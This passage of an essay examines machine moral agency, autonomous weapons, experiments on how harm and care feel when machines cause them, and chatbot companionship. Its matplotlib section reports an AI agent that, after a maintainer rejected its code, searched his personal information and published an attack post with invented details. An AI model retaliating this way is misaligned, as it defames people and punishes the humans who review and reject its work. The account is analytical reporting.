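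One possible explanation is that valuing something, as opposed to knowing that it is valuable, requires feeling. A clerk at an auction house might know the price of every painting but never have seen why anybody would want one. The clerk lacks something, but he can still have a duty not to burn the paintings, and he breaks it if he does. If the comparison is fair, a being without feelings might lack concern and still have duties. Its victims could then say that it wronged them, whether or not it deserved the blame we direct at cruel people.

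In the thesis *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) allows for such a being by separating agents whose actions can be wrong from agents who can also be responsible for them. Véliz would disagree, because she holds that calling something a moral agent means treating it as a fit target for praise and blame. She criticises *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* for separating the source of an action from the one responsible for it. Young children are a problem for her view, though, because we tell a four-year-old that it was wrong to hit his sister long before we hold him fully responsible.

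Véliz also worries that if we treat algorithms as moral agents, the people who design and use them will escape blame and grow reckless. Locking a robot in a cell would only look like punishment, because it doesn't value freedom. These are good reasons to be careful about what we say in court, but they don't settle whether a machine could have duties. Two agents can be at fault for the same harm, as when a manager orders an employee to cheat a customer.

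Some of her other evidence is dated. She writes that we can't persuade an algorithm with reasons but can only program it, and that a killer robot couldn't become a pacifist after thinking about the consequences. That fairly described the systems that picked out customers for poor-quality colleges. It fits language models less well, since at least one agent in the Hugging Face break-in refused to take part and described the attack as malicious. The refusal might be a trained habit of speech rather than a response to a reason, and it isn't evidence either way about feeling. But because of it, her argument now has to rest on feeling alone.

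Neither view implies that existing machines are moral agents. Semler argues in the thesis that current systems, including language models, lack the mental states that intentional action requires and show only minimal moral competence. Semler's standard for intentional action is stricter than the formal test of intention, which even a thermostat can pass.

### What the two views imply about killing

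Killing is a hard case for the view that a moral agent must have felt pain. Suppose a human assassin and a moral zombie each painlessly kill a sleeping man. The human's knowledge of pain doesn't help him see why this is wrong, because the victim feels none. The human has no experience of being dead, either. He knows the act is grave because the victim had plans, people who would miss him, and perhaps forty more years to live, and a zombie could know all of that too.

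Véliz could answer that only a being that has enjoyed its life can grasp what the man lost. Fully understanding the loss plausibly does require such enjoyment, but having a duty does not, because a person who had never enjoyed anything would still wrong the man by killing him. The case of killing therefore supports Semler's side, but only if a being without feelings can have duties at all.

The two views would differ only about a machine much more capable than today's autonomous drones. On either view, today's drones wrong nobody, and if a drone's victim was wronged, a person wronged them by designing, ordering or launching the drone.

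### Permissions that do not carry over

Moral rules about harm assume that whoever follows them has a life to protect and can be at fault. Some of these rules give strange results when we apply them to a machine that has no rights or duties.

Suppose a runaway lorry is heading for five strangers, and a driver could save them by blocking it with her car. She would die, so morality doesn't require her to do it. If she were instead a passenger in a self-driving car, the car would have no life of its own to protect, and a regulator who counted everyone equally might have it block the lorry, since one death is better than five. She would then lose the permission she had as a driver not to sacrifice herself. We could program the car to act on her behalf and keep out of the way, but a state that must value all its citizens equally may find that hard to allow. Either way, we can't find the right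 rule for the car just by asking what a good driver would do.

A frightened soldier at a checkpoint fires on a car that fails to stop, and kills a family. His fear and the few seconds he had to decide may partly excuse him, but an excuse only reduces his blame. It doesn't make the killing permissible, and the same killing by a robot would also be wrong. The robot's lack of fear is therefore no reason to hold it to stricter rules. We should still tolerate less error from the robot in advance, because engineers can often test it for months before anyone's life depends on it, while nobody can train all the fear out of a soldier.

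The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whom Semler cites, thinks unmanned weapons might behave more ethically than people because fear and frustration don't affect them. Even if he is right, his argument is about the number of wrongful deaths and leaves open whether each death is worse when a machine causes it.

Most people think it is wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley that would otherwise kill five others. A common explanation is that the pusher treats the man as a tool. If the wrong lies in the pusher's attitude, and a robot has no such attitude, then it seems, strangely, that a robot may push him. Anyone could then use a robot to bring about permissibly what they may not bring about themselves.

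We can avoid this by starting from the man's rights. He has a claim against everyone not to be used in this way, and an engineer who programs a robot to push him uses him as much as if she had pushed him herself. Even if the robot learned to push people without anyone wanting it to, his claim gives the engineers a reason to forbid it. A rule such as "never kill civilians" likewise protects people whatever the machine's goal was.

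Rules of that kind are blunt. Suppose a drone destroys a weapons factory and kills ten civilians next door. As with the tactical bomber and the terror bomber, whether anything could justify the deaths may depend on what the drone was aiming at, and investigators may be unable to tell from its software.

Machines can also change *who* gets hurt. Suppose human drivers would kill 100 people in a city next year, while self-driving cars would kill 40, of whom 25 would have survived among human drivers. Switching to self-driving cars would save 85 people and kill 25 others. By the counterfactual formula, the switch harms each of the 25, and their families may feel that the city sacrificed their relatives to save strangers. But a new road layout can have the same effect, so the problem isn't unique to machines.

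### Four ways to kill a soldier

Several philosophers and lawyers think that killing someone with an autonomous weapon is a distinct wrong, even when the weapon kills only people a soldier could lawfully have killed. To test this, suppose four soldiers die instantly in the same war. Each was a lawful target and loses the same number of years of life, so all four are harmed equally.

| Killer | Who picks out this victim? | Why the killing happens |
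|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Nobody | An engineer wanted to close a road |
| Hateful sniper | The sniper, who can see his face | The sniper hates his people and enjoys killing them |
| Distant bomber | Nobody, because the pilot aims at a building | The pilot has orders to destroy a headquarters |
| Autonomous drone | The drone's software | A commander launched it to stop an advance |

The best-known argument that it is worse to be killed by a machine rests on human dignity. The philosopher Peter Asaro holds that killing respects this dignity only if a human has recognised the victim as a person and considered what the death means. Christof Heyns, a lawyer who was the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, argued that machines which decide whom to kill reduce people to targets and take away their chance to appeal to another person's humanity.

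The drone fails these conditions, but so does the landmine. A pilot who attacks a building considers the building and not the man inside it, while a sniper considers his victim carefully. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher finds it hard to see why it should matter to victims whether a pilot or a program kills them, since they are equally helpless either way. Daniel Lim also rejects attempts to derive a special objection to autonomous weapons from dignity. Amanda Sharkey, who works on the ethics of robots, accepts that these weapons offend against dignity in several senses, but says that other weapons do too. She advises opponents of autonomous weapons not to rely on dignity alone.

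A defender of the argument can consistently accept the comparison and condemn mines and high-altitude bombing as well. Many states have banned anti-personnel mines, but mainly because of the harm they do, since they go on maiming civilians for years after a war. And if the drone has the same fault as the bomber, that fault isn't peculiar to machines.

In 2016 the philosopher Robert Sparrow based a second argument on respect. He drew on Thomas Nagel's idea that even in war, hostility must be directed at an enemy *as a person*, and suggested that using autonomous weapons treats enemies like vermin. In the case of the bomber, Sparrow can again say that a thin relationship remains, because somebody decided to attack the people in that building. But somebody also decided to launch the drone. The difference is how specific the decision was. If the pilot was told to flatten a district, while the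 drone's commander had a photograph of one particular officer, the decision to launch the drone was more personal.

Sparrow accepts that respect depends partly on convention. Societies disagree about how to treat a corpse respectfully, but a person can still insult the dead by breaking local customs. If most people come to see killing by machine as a form of contempt, an army that kills this way knowingly expresses contempt. This would be a real wrong that the bomber might not commit, though it could fade if people got used to the weapons.

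Better programming may not make a machine able to respect an enemy. Sparrow (2021) argues in *Why machines cannot be moral* that attempts to build ethics into machines rest on a flawed understanding of ethics. If so, a drone that followed every rule of war would be a safer weapon, but it would have no more respect for its enemies than a mine does.

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made a third argument in 2015. They claimed that nobody can reduce moral judgement to a set of rules, and that a machine can't act for the right reasons even when it does the right thing, so it is troubling to let machines make decisions about life and death. Semler replies that the point about rules applies only to machines programmed to follow them, and not to a machine that deliberated, whether or not it was conscious.

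The sniper is an awkward case for this argument because he kills a lawful target for a terrible reason, while the drone has no bad reason, or perhaps no reason at all. If reasons matter, his killing looks worse than the drone's. Defenders could answer that a decent commander wouldn't want to deploy him either. That is true, but much of our unease comes from expecting him to shoot prisoners or children sooner or later. If we suppose that he never will, our remaining unease seems to be a judgement on his character more than a complaint his victim could make, since a victim shot by a bored sniper under identical orders loses just as much.

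Semler's thesis points to a better version, in which the person who hands over the decision commits the wrong. On this account, delegating moral decisions to AI systems is wrong even if the results are reliable and accurate, because what should have been a moral action becomes mere behaviour. Launching the drone and laying the mine were actions, but choosing this soldier was nobody's action, although that choice may have called for judgement.

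How much the loss of human judgement matters depends on the decision. Little is lost if a drone attacks an empty tank in the desert, but much more is lost if it has to tell whether a man on the ground is reaching for a rifle or trying to surrender. A landmine can't make that distinction, and a bomber's crew is too far away to try. A drone can make a rough attempt, so people will be more tempted to hand such decisions to drones than they were to mines. That is a serious reason to limit these weapons, but it doesn't show that being killed by one is worse for a soldier than being killed by a bomb.

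### The weapons talks at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. A group of government experts has met under the convention since 2017 and works by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. The group's current mandate is to draft elements of a possible instrument, without deciding in advance whether it would be binding, and to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026.

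As of early October 2026, states still have no treaty on autonomous weapons. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had asked them to conclude one by 2026, and has called machines that can kill without human control morally repugnant. The UN General Assembly has passed resolutions on the subject by large majorities, but they aren't binding.

Many of the proposals would ban weapons that nobody can use without breaking the laws of war, and require human judgement and control over the rest. These duties would fall on states and commanders. A government could accept them whether it thinks a drone violates its victim's dignity or sees the drone as another way to deliver a bomb.

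## How an injury feels when a machine inflicts it

What people believe about the cause of an injury can change how much it hurts. This doesn't apply to a soldier who dies instantly, but most injured people survive. If a shove from a person hurts more than an equally hard shove from a robot, replacing the person with a robot reduces the harm even when the bruises are identical. The same beliefs might also make kind treatment from a machine less comforting.

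### Pain that somebody meant

In *The Sting of Intentional Pain*, Gray and Wegner (2008) gave 43 people electric shocks on the wrist, at a voltage set to be very uncomfortable for each of them. Participants believed that a partner in the next room was choosing their tasks, sometimes between rating a shock and comparing the pitch of two tones. The partner actually worked for the experimenters.

In one group, the partner chose the shock and the participant received it. In the other, the partner chose the tones, but the participant knew that the set-up would deliver the opposite and that the partner was unaware of this. Participants in both groups saw the choice and the coming task on a screen beforehand, so surprise can't explain the result.

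On a seven-point scale, participants rated the intended shocks 3.62 on average and the unintended ones 3.00, although the two groups had rated a set of practice shocks similarly. The gap is about two-thirds of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's scores vary). A randomly chosen person from the intended-shock group would report more pain than a randomly chosen person from the other group a little over two times in three.

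People normally get used to a repeated shock, and ratings in the unintended group fell steadily over time, but ratings in the intended group did not. If this also holds outside the laboratory, the effect of malice would grow with repetition, which would matter a lot for someone whose colleague torments them every day. However, the experiment had only five blocks of shocks, so it is weak evidence about harm that continues for much longer.

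Gray (2012), in *The Power of Good Intentions*, added a group whose partner meant well. These participants heard that their partner believed each shock would earn them a ticket in a $50 lottery. After adjusting for the practice ratings of the 72 people he analysed, Gray found these averages:

| How the participant saw the shock | Average pain rating | Difference from unintended |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 4.48 | +0.25 |
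| Unintended | 4.23 | |
| Kindly meant | 3.95 | −0.28 |

Malice and kindness seem to have had almost equal and opposite effects. Gray reports both differences as statistically significant, but that is hard to reconcile with the standard errors he gives, which measure the uncertainty in each average. They imply a standard error of about 0.17 for the first difference and 0.18 for the second. A difference normally has to be about twice its standard error to count as significant, and each of these is only about one and a half times its standard error. The difference of 0.53 between malicious and kindly meant shocks is nearly three times its standard error, so the evidence for it is much stronger than for either of the smaller differences.

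Gray describes the result for malice as a replication of the 2008 finding. But he was an author of both studies, so a replication by another laboratory with a few hundred participants would be much better evidence.

### Why an unintended shock is not a machine's shock

The unintended shocks do not show that harm by a mindless machine hurts less, because a person made a choice in those conditions too. The partner picked the harmless task, and the equipment turned that considerate choice into a painful one. The nearest hospital case is a nurse who enters the right dose on a pump that somebody has wired wrongly. When a dosing program miscalculates by itself, there is no such considerate choice behind the harm.

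Gray's participants rated how far their partner had their best interests at heart. The partner who had tried to spare them scored 4.17 out of 5, the one with the lottery tickets 3.68 and the malicious one 2.63. Yet the shocks from the partner who had tried to spare them seem to have hurt slightly more than those from the partner with the lottery tickets. Gray argues that pain depends on whether an intention is kind or cruel, but that alone would not explain this difference. Perhaps kindness soothes pain only when the painful act is itself meant to help, as with a nurse's injection.

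Only the practice shocks came from a computer alone. In the 2012 study, their average rating was about 4.29, close to the later rating for unintended shocks. But the practice shocks always came first, when the sensation was new, so we can't separate the effect of the machine from that of the order.

Gray's second experiment did compare a person with a machine directly, but it used a pleasant experience. Participants sat against a vibrating massage pad, and either their partner or a computer chose when it came on. They rated the partner's massages 4.72 out of 7 for pleasure and the computer's 4.44, although the massages were identical. Gray analysed data from only 16 people, after excluding two who doubted the story and two who felt uneasy with their partner. The computer also chose at random, so we can't tell from this result how people would react to a machine that seemed to be choosing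 massages for their sake.

A third experiment compared kindness with indifference. Gray gave 87 passers-by the same sweet in a box with a handwritten note. Some notes said the sender had picked the sweet just for them, while others said the sender didn't care and had picked at random. People who got the kind note rated the taste as sweeter (3.57 against 2.98 on a five-point scale), but they didn't rate the sweet as any bigger, so the note hadn't simply raised every rating.

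Politeness could explain some of this, because people may rate an experience more highly when someone meant well by it. Gray took precautions, such as telling participants in the first two experiments that their partner wouldn't see their ratings, but he accepts that politeness may still have played a part. He suggests telling some people about the intention before the experience and others only afterwards, since learning of it afterwards can change what people report but not what they felt at the time.

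### Exclusion by a computer

Research on ostracism, or social exclusion, suggests the opposite. Psychologists often study it with Cyberball, an on-screen game in which a participant passes a ball with two other players. The participant usually believes the other players are real people, but they are programmed by the experimenters. In the exclusion version, the participant receives only 5 to 10% of the throws. Even this brief exclusion lowers people's mood and their reported sense of belonging, control, self-esteem and meaningful existence.

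Zadro, Williams and Richardson (2004), in *How low can you go*, expected exclusion to do no harm if participants believed that a computer was excluding them, but the harm was comparable to that of exclusion by people. In a second study, they told some participants that the other players, human or computer, were following a script, so nobody could have been snubbing them on purpose. The exclusion was still similarly unpleasant. They conclude that people have a primitive, automatic sensitivity to even slight signs of exclusion.

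This conflicts with the shock experiments, where it mattered whether the partner had meant the harm. One possible explanation is that exclusion does some of its harm even when no one intends it. Participants who hardly ever get the ball have less control over the game, whoever is withholding it, and some of their answers may simply reflect this. Also, "comparable" effects may not be equal, because an experiment can easily miss a modest difference.

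Another possibility is that people can't help seeing an attitude in a machine that ignores them. Erel, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Excluded by Robots*, built a physical version of the game with two robots that looked nothing like people. One resembled a desk lamp, and the other was a small ball rolling on a dome. A magnet on a hidden arm moved the game ball around the table, while the robots turned to follow it as if throwing and catching. Each game had 39 throws and took about five minutes. The participant received 4, 13 or 29 of the throws, depending on which of three groups of 12 they were in.

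Those who received four throws reported a worse mood and less sense of control, belonging and meaningful existence than the other groups. Their self-esteem was not reliably lower than that of people who got a fair share, but people who got most of the throws had higher self-esteem than either group. Erel and colleagues also used a test that is harder to fake, in which people decide as quickly as they can whether a string of letters is a word. People tend to be slower with negative words unless the words fit their current situation. The excluded group were not slower with words such as "invisible", which suggests that exclusion was on their minds.

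In interviews, most of the excluded participants attributed their treatment to the robots' behaviour and intent. One compared it to a person deciding to throw only to someone else, and another wondered whether something was wrong with her. Several were surprised by their own reactions. One said, "I started convincing myself that they are robots", but noticed that she was feeling things anyway.

Erel and colleagues had no comparison group of participants excluded by people, so their experiment can't show whether exclusion by robots hurts less. It does suggest that knowing a thing is mechanical gives only limited protection against feeling hurt by it. But an animator had designed gestures for the robots, such as greeting, following and throwing, and earlier studies of each robot had found that people experienced the interaction as social. A ball machine that jammed and stopped serving one player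 might only have annoyed people.

### Rejection at the time and afterwards

Answers given minutes after a game also can't show how people think about an injury later. Job applications are a better test, because most applicants care about the outcome and those who are rejected have reason to wonder why.

Arlinghaus, Schedler and Maier (2025), in *Why Always Me?*, compared people's reactions to online rejection by a person and by an algorithm. Immediate emotions did not differ significantly, but rejection by a person led to more rumination (going over the event repeatedly), by 0.51 standard deviations, and more self-blame, by 0.46. A difference of half a standard deviation means that if someone rejected by a person were randomly paired with someone rejected by an algorithm, the first would ruminate more about 64% of the time.

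This may be because applicants explained the two kinds of rejection differently. After an algorithm rejected them, they more often said that they had failed to match some impersonal requirement or would suit a different job better, whereas after a person rejected them, they more often thought that they had sent a weak application or were worse than the other candidates. A person's rejection can seem like a judgement from someone who has looked at the applicant, which is harder to dismiss than a failure to match a list of requirements.

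Arlinghaus and colleagues conclude that the two rejections feel alike in the moment but differ in how people cope with them. The evidence for the difference in coping is stronger than the evidence that they feel alike. Immediate negative emotion was 0.33 standard deviations higher after human rejection, a difference that narrowly missed significance, so a larger study might well find that human rejection hurts more from the start. The results still suggest a possible way to reconcile the ball games with the shocks. Exclusion may hurt automatically at first, whoever is responsible, and the difference may appear once people start asking what it meant.

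*For me or against me* reports six experiments, with 2,794 people in total, in which participants thought an unfavourable decision was fairer when it came from AI than when it came from a person, and reacted to it less negatively. The AI seemed unemotional to them, so it presumably held nothing against them. The difference shrank when the researchers reminded participants that AI can be biased. The milder reaction therefore depends on a belief about the AI that may be false, and someone could stop believing it after learning that a hiring program marked down applicants from her neighbourhood.

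A machine's rejection could also hurt in a way that these measures don't capture. *Algorithmic Resume Screening and Organisational Dehumanisation* addresses the concern that applicants screened by an algorithm will feel that the company sees them as numbers or objects. They might feel insulted even if they don't brood about their own failings. Philosophers make a similar complaint about dignity against autonomous weapons, but a rejected applicant, unlike a person killed by a weapon, lives to feel the insult. The insult would come from the company, though, because it chose to have a program read the applications.

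### Less blame and less credit

*Bad News?* (Garvey, Kim and Duhachek, 2023) tested whether people take bad news better from a machine because it seems to lack malice, and respond less positively to good news from one because it seems to lack goodwill. The news came as offers of products and services. When an offer was worse than people had expected, they were more satisfied and more likely to buy if an AI agent made it than if a person did. When an offer was better than expected, they responded more positively to a person.

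Garvey and colleagues concluded that both effects occur because people see weaker intentions behind an AI's offer. A hotel clerk who charges a guest £40 more than the advertised price might seem greedy, and one who charges £40 less might seem generous. A booking program that did either would seem only to have applied a rule. When the researchers made the AI seem more human, people gave it more credit for good offers and more blame for bad ones.

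A company could exploit this by having software deliver its price rises and staff deliver its discounts. Garvey and colleagues discuss the ethics of using AI to get round customers' resistance. The guest in the example would be £40 worse off either way but might complain less if software delivered the news, so the material harm can last longer when the injury feels smaller. How onlookers assign blame is a separate matter, since they haven't lost the £40.

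People also discount sympathy when they believe it comes from a machine. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 people were asked about emotional situations in their lives and shown replies. An AI had written every reply, but some participants believed that a person had. They rated the replies as more empathic and supportive than the others did, and had more positive feelings and fewer negative ones after reading them. Participants gave lower ratings when they suspected that the supposed human writer had used AI.

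Zhao's *Replication of Study 1a*, a 2025 class project, repeated the first of these studies with a different language model. Participants described a recent emotional experience and waited a minute for a reply. Among the 272 people in the final analysis, the supposedly human replies scored 0.47 standard deviations higher for empathy, compared with 0.34 in the original. Unlike the pair of shock experiments, this repeat came from outside the original team, although the original study's main author gave advice.

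Zhao also asked separately about three parts of empathy: recognising a feeling, sharing it and being motivated to help. The label made a clear difference to the last two, but the difference for recognition was smaller and not statistically significant. Rubin and colleagues likewise found that replies stressing shared feeling and care produced most of the effect. People seem fairly willing to accept that a program has understood them, but much less so that it cares.

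*AI-Generated Empathy*, a review in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, reports that readers tend to judge AI replies as more empathic than replies written by people. The label and the wording therefore have opposite effects, and readers could prefer a chatbot's reply to a friend's clumsy one. People still tend to prefer human empathy, sometimes even when they have to wait for it. Long attachments to chatbots may change these reactions, but none of these experiments lasted long enough for one to form.

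None of these studies covered the equivalent question about cruelty. The steering experiments suggest that a program good at comforting people would probably also be good at insulting them. The victim might discount an insult because it came from a machine, and still be hurt more by it than by a crude insult from a person.

### Whether the two discounts are equal

The harm discount is how much less an injury hurts when it comes from a machine, and the care discount is how much less a kindness helps. If the two are equal, replacing people with machines weakens both effects a little, by the same amount. If the care discount is larger, the replacement takes away more of the comfort of being helped than of the pain of being hurt, most of which remains.

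Garvey and colleagues' explanation suggests a simple model:

felt effect = effect of the event itself + (weight × apparent goodwill)

Suppose apparent goodwill runs from −10 for an obvious enemy to +10 for a devoted friend, and has a weight of 2 in how the recipient feels. A person's malice then makes the recipient feel 20 points worse, and a person's devotion makes them feel 20 points better. If people see only a quarter as much intention in a machine, its hostility or kindness changes how they feel by 5 points in either direction, which is 15 points less than when a person is responsible.

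The model makes the two discounts equal only because it applies the same weight and the same one-quarter figure to hostility and concern. Gray cites a large body of research in which bad events affect people more strongly than good ones, so hostility might deserve a larger weight, which would increase the harm discount. But people might also see more hostility than concern in the same machine, which would reduce it. Erel and colleagues' participants readily thought a lamp was leaving them out, while Zhao's doubted that a program cared about them.

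The published figures look similar at first sight:

| What people received | What they reported | Extra effect of a human source, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| A job rejection (Arlinghaus and colleagues) | Immediate negative emotion | 0.33 (not significant) |
| | Self-blame | 0.46 |
| | Rumination | 0.51 |
| A sympathetic reply (Rubin and colleagues, first study) | Empathy in the reply | 0.34 |
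| A sympathetic reply (Zhao) | Empathy in the reply | 0.47 |
| | Shared warmth, energy and trust | 0.37 |

But the rows for rejection and sympathy can't be compared directly, because the rejected applicants described their own state of mind, whereas most of the figures for sympathy are ratings of the message. Someone could give a chatbot's reply a lower mark for empathy and feel just as much better for having read it, although Rubin and colleagues also found a difference in feelings, which makes that less likely.

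The events also differ in how much of their effect depends on the other person's attitude. A shock hurts and a massage feels pleasant whoever is behind it. An insult or a message of sympathy works mainly through the attitude it expresses, so its source should matter more. It would be fairer to compare a shock with a massage, and an insult with a kind remark. Comparing a machine's shock with a machine's sympathy would probably make the care discount look larger than it is. Cyberball doesn't fit this idea well, because exclusion seems to hurt mostly through the attitude it expresses, yet the source made little difference.

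No experiment described so far measures both discounts in the same people. One that did could work like this:

1. Each participant rates a range of shocks and massages, on a scale from −50 to +50, with no story about where they come from. The experimenters pick a shock that the participant puts at −20 and a massage at +20.
2. The participant then receives each of them from a person who has chosen it and from a program that has chosen it, in random order. The person and the program have the same information and the same apparent reason for choosing.
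3. In a separate condition the program chooses at random, which shows whether people respond to the program's apparent aim or merely to the absence of a person.
4. Some participants learn the source before the event and others only after it, as Gray proposed, to separate what they felt from what they thought they ought to say.
5. Everyone answers again a week later, since the difference between human and algorithmic rejection was clearest in how people dwelt on it.
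6. Other participants go through the same steps with written insults and kind remarks.

Suppose the shock averages −28 from a person and −22 from the program, while the massage averages +27 from a person and +19 from the program. The harm discount is then 6 points and the care discount is 8, so replacing the person with a program weakens the response to the massage more than the response to the shock. The experimenters would also have to ask participants what they believed about the program's author, because a participant who suspects a sadistic engineer is reacting to a person.

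A small study couldn't settle whether the two discounts differ. If each participant received only one event from one source, the experiment would need about 780 people in each of four groups, or over 3,100 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.2 standard deviations between them. Giving every participant all four events would reduce that number considerably. Gray's massage-pad study, with 16 participants, could have detected only a much bigger difference.

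### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In laboratory studies, the experimenter tells participants who is supposed to have hurt them. No one told Scott Shambaugh who was responsible when he was hurt in February 2026. He is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a very widely used library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, and he describes what happened in a series of blog posts titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

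An agent calling itself MJ Rathbun had submitted a change to the library's code. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run AI agents on their own computers with little supervision. Shambaugh rejected the change because the project requires a human who understands any new code. Willison (2026), a programmer who wrote about the case on 12 February, notes that the task was labelled for first-time contributors. The agent then looked through Shambaugh's past work and searched for personal information about him. It published a post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as fact.

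His reaction fits the harm discount in one respect. He told the agent's unknown owner that he wasn't upset. He also writes that he can handle a blog post, and that watching young AI agents get angry is "funny, almost endearing". People seldom describe a human stranger's public attack on their character that way. But he then writes that the appropriate response is "terror".

The insult seems to have hurt him little, perhaps because he did not value the agent's opinion of him much, but he fears the effect such posts can have on other readers. A future employer might ask a chatbot about him, and the chatbot might find the post and repeat that he is a bigot. His reputation depends on what readers believe about him, so he can't limit the damage by refusing to take the agent seriously. He also thinks a similar attack would work today against someone with a real secret.

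The owner later came forward anonymously and said nobody had told the agent to write the post. According to this account, the owner usually sent it replies of five to ten words, and after the criticism began told it only to act more professionally. The file that set the agent's personality described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to back down, but also not to be an asshole. In his follow-up post, Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the owner directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an AI.

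By Shambaugh's own estimate, there was a one-in-four chance that a person had meant to humiliate him. The experiments didn't include this uncertainty, which could make an injury feel better or worse. A victim who thinks a malfunction is more likely may shrug the injury off, as the rejected applicants did when they put their rejection down to mismatched criteria. One who can't rule out a hidden enemy may keep wondering who it is, and anyone who wants to hurt people without seeming to could exploit this uncertainty by using an agent. Shambaugh thinks it doesn't matter much which explanation is right, because this kind of harassment is now easy to produce and hard to trace either way.

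The agent also apologised, in the discussion of its code and in a post of its own, but the attack stayed online. When a person apologises, it can ease an injury partly because the person takes back the contempt that the injury expressed. If Shambaugh never felt much contempt from the agent, it had little to take back, and its apology could not ease his fear of the next agent.

We can't tell from one man's account how most people would feel. Shambaugh understands the technology, and his colleagues and large readership mostly took his side. A teenager who woke up to a thousand words about her failings, drawn from her old posts, might not find the author endearing, even if she knew it was a program.

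## Harm done through companionship and apparent care

MJ Rathbun's insults hardly hurt Shambaugh, perhaps because he had no bond with the agent. Many people do bond with chatbots. Some use companion apps such as Replika, which offers an artificial friend or partner, or Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters. Others only wanted homework help from ChatGPT and ended up confiding in it. These people may be harmed by what looks like care, from a chatbot that may feel nothing. If any kind of harm is unique to machines, this seems a likely candidate.

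### How a bond makes someone easier to hurt

Suppose a widower starts talking to a companion app in the evenings. The app keeps a note that his wife died in March, and asks how he is sleeping. This caring conduct leads him to trust the app, so he tells it things he hasn't told his daughter, such as how much he drinks. He also comes to rely on it, and stops ringing a friend who used to keep him company on Sundays. After six months the app has a record of most of his weaknesses, and there are fewer people around to contradict it.

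The app can now harm him in ways it couldn't on the first evening. If it tells him he needn't mention his drinking to his doctor, he is more likely to believe it than he would a stranger. It could use what he has confided to keep him talking or paying. If the company changes the app or closes it, he loses his main companion overnight. None of this requires hostility, and the bad advice could be a mistake.

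For *She's Like a Person but Better*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) surveyed 204 people who used Replika or ChatGPT for more than three hours a week, and interviewed 30 heavy users. People liked replies that fitted their mood, as well as things no friend can offer, such as constant availability and endless tolerance. Some used Replika as a writing assistant and some used ChatGPT as a confidant, so people who trust a program to help with a spreadsheet can apparently come to trust it to help with a bereavement. The researchers recruited heavy users on purpose, so their results can't show how common such bonds are.

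Many of these users were deeply attached to a chatbot but denied that it had "real" human qualities such as sentience. So the attachment doesn't depend on mistaking the program for a person.

### What the experiments found

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiment, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The team came from MIT and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and compulsive use.

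The assigned conditions made little or no difference. The first version of the paper reported that people who used a voice were slightly less lonely at the end than people who typed, after adjusting for how long each person had used the chatbot. A later version reports no significant effect of the conditions. The adjustment was questionable because the voices led people to talk for longer (about six minutes a day with the expressive voice, compared with just over four by text). Adjusting for something the treatment has changed undoes some of the benefit of random assignment.

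The clearer result is that people who spent more time with the chatbot finished the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjusting for their scores at the start. But participants chose how much time to spend, so this doesn't show that heavy use caused the loneliness. A participant whose partner left her in the second week might have both felt lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more, and adjusting for her starting score wouldn't account for the break-up. To find out whether heavy use causes loneliness, researchers would have to randomly assign people to use the chatbot for, say, ten minutes or an hour a day.

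The study's heavy users also spent fairly little time with ChatGPT. Participants averaged about five minutes a day, the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes, and 71.5% had never used a companion app. The study therefore provides little evidence about someone like the widower. It also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT at all was good or bad for people.

A smaller study did compare a chatbot with alternatives. Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues randomly assigned 296 first-year students to one of three daily activities for two weeks, according to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. Some texted another first-year student they didn't know, some talked to "Sam", a chatbot the researchers had built to act as an ideal supportive friend, and some wrote a one-sentence diary entry. Only the students who texted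 a person were less lonely afterwards. Sam did no better than the diary on loneliness, although students reported less negative mood after talking to Sam than after writing in the diary.

Whether Sam harmed anyone depends on what would have happened otherwise, as it did for the patient whose overdose was better than no drug at all. Sam did no harm and a little good compared with the diary, but left people lonelier than texting another student would have. Texting is the right comparison for a student who would otherwise have made a friend, while the diary may be closer for a housebound person who would otherwise have spoken to nobody. Dunn similarly suggests that companions might be more valuable to isolated elderly people than to students. The study doesn't show that chatbots make people lonelier, as its authors say.

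Sam's messages expressed more empathy than the human partners' did, so a lack of kind words can't explain the result. Li suggests that people feel less lonely when they can give support as well as receive it, and the students did respond more warmly to people than to Sam. This explanation is plausible but untested. The human partner was also at the same university and could have become a real friend, which may have mattered more than the chance to give support. A chatbot that pretended to need looking after could test Li's idea, but building one would be worrying. Fang and colleagues cite earlier research on Replika in which emotionally dependent users often felt that the chatbot had needs they had to meet.

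### Sudden changes and difficult goodbyes

In February 2023, Replika's maker removed erotic role-play from the app, and many users complained that their companion had become somebody else. *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas et al., 2024) found that users mourned to the extent that they thought their companion's identity had been lost, and that they valued the "new" companion less. In further studies, users of companion apps reported feeling closer to their companion than to their best human friend. These are committed users describing themselves, so they may overstate their grief or differ from most customers, but there is no good reason to think they made it up.

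Such a loss can be a real harm even if the bond was good for the user overall. Suppose the widower's welfare would be 50 without the app. With it, his welfare is 60 for two years, then 40 for the six months after the company closes it. He is better off overall than if he had never installed it, because he gains 10 points for 24 months and loses 10 for six. But the closure still harms him, since he would otherwise have spent those six months at 60. Similarly, people don't usually conclude that a happy marriage was a mistake because it ended in bereavement.

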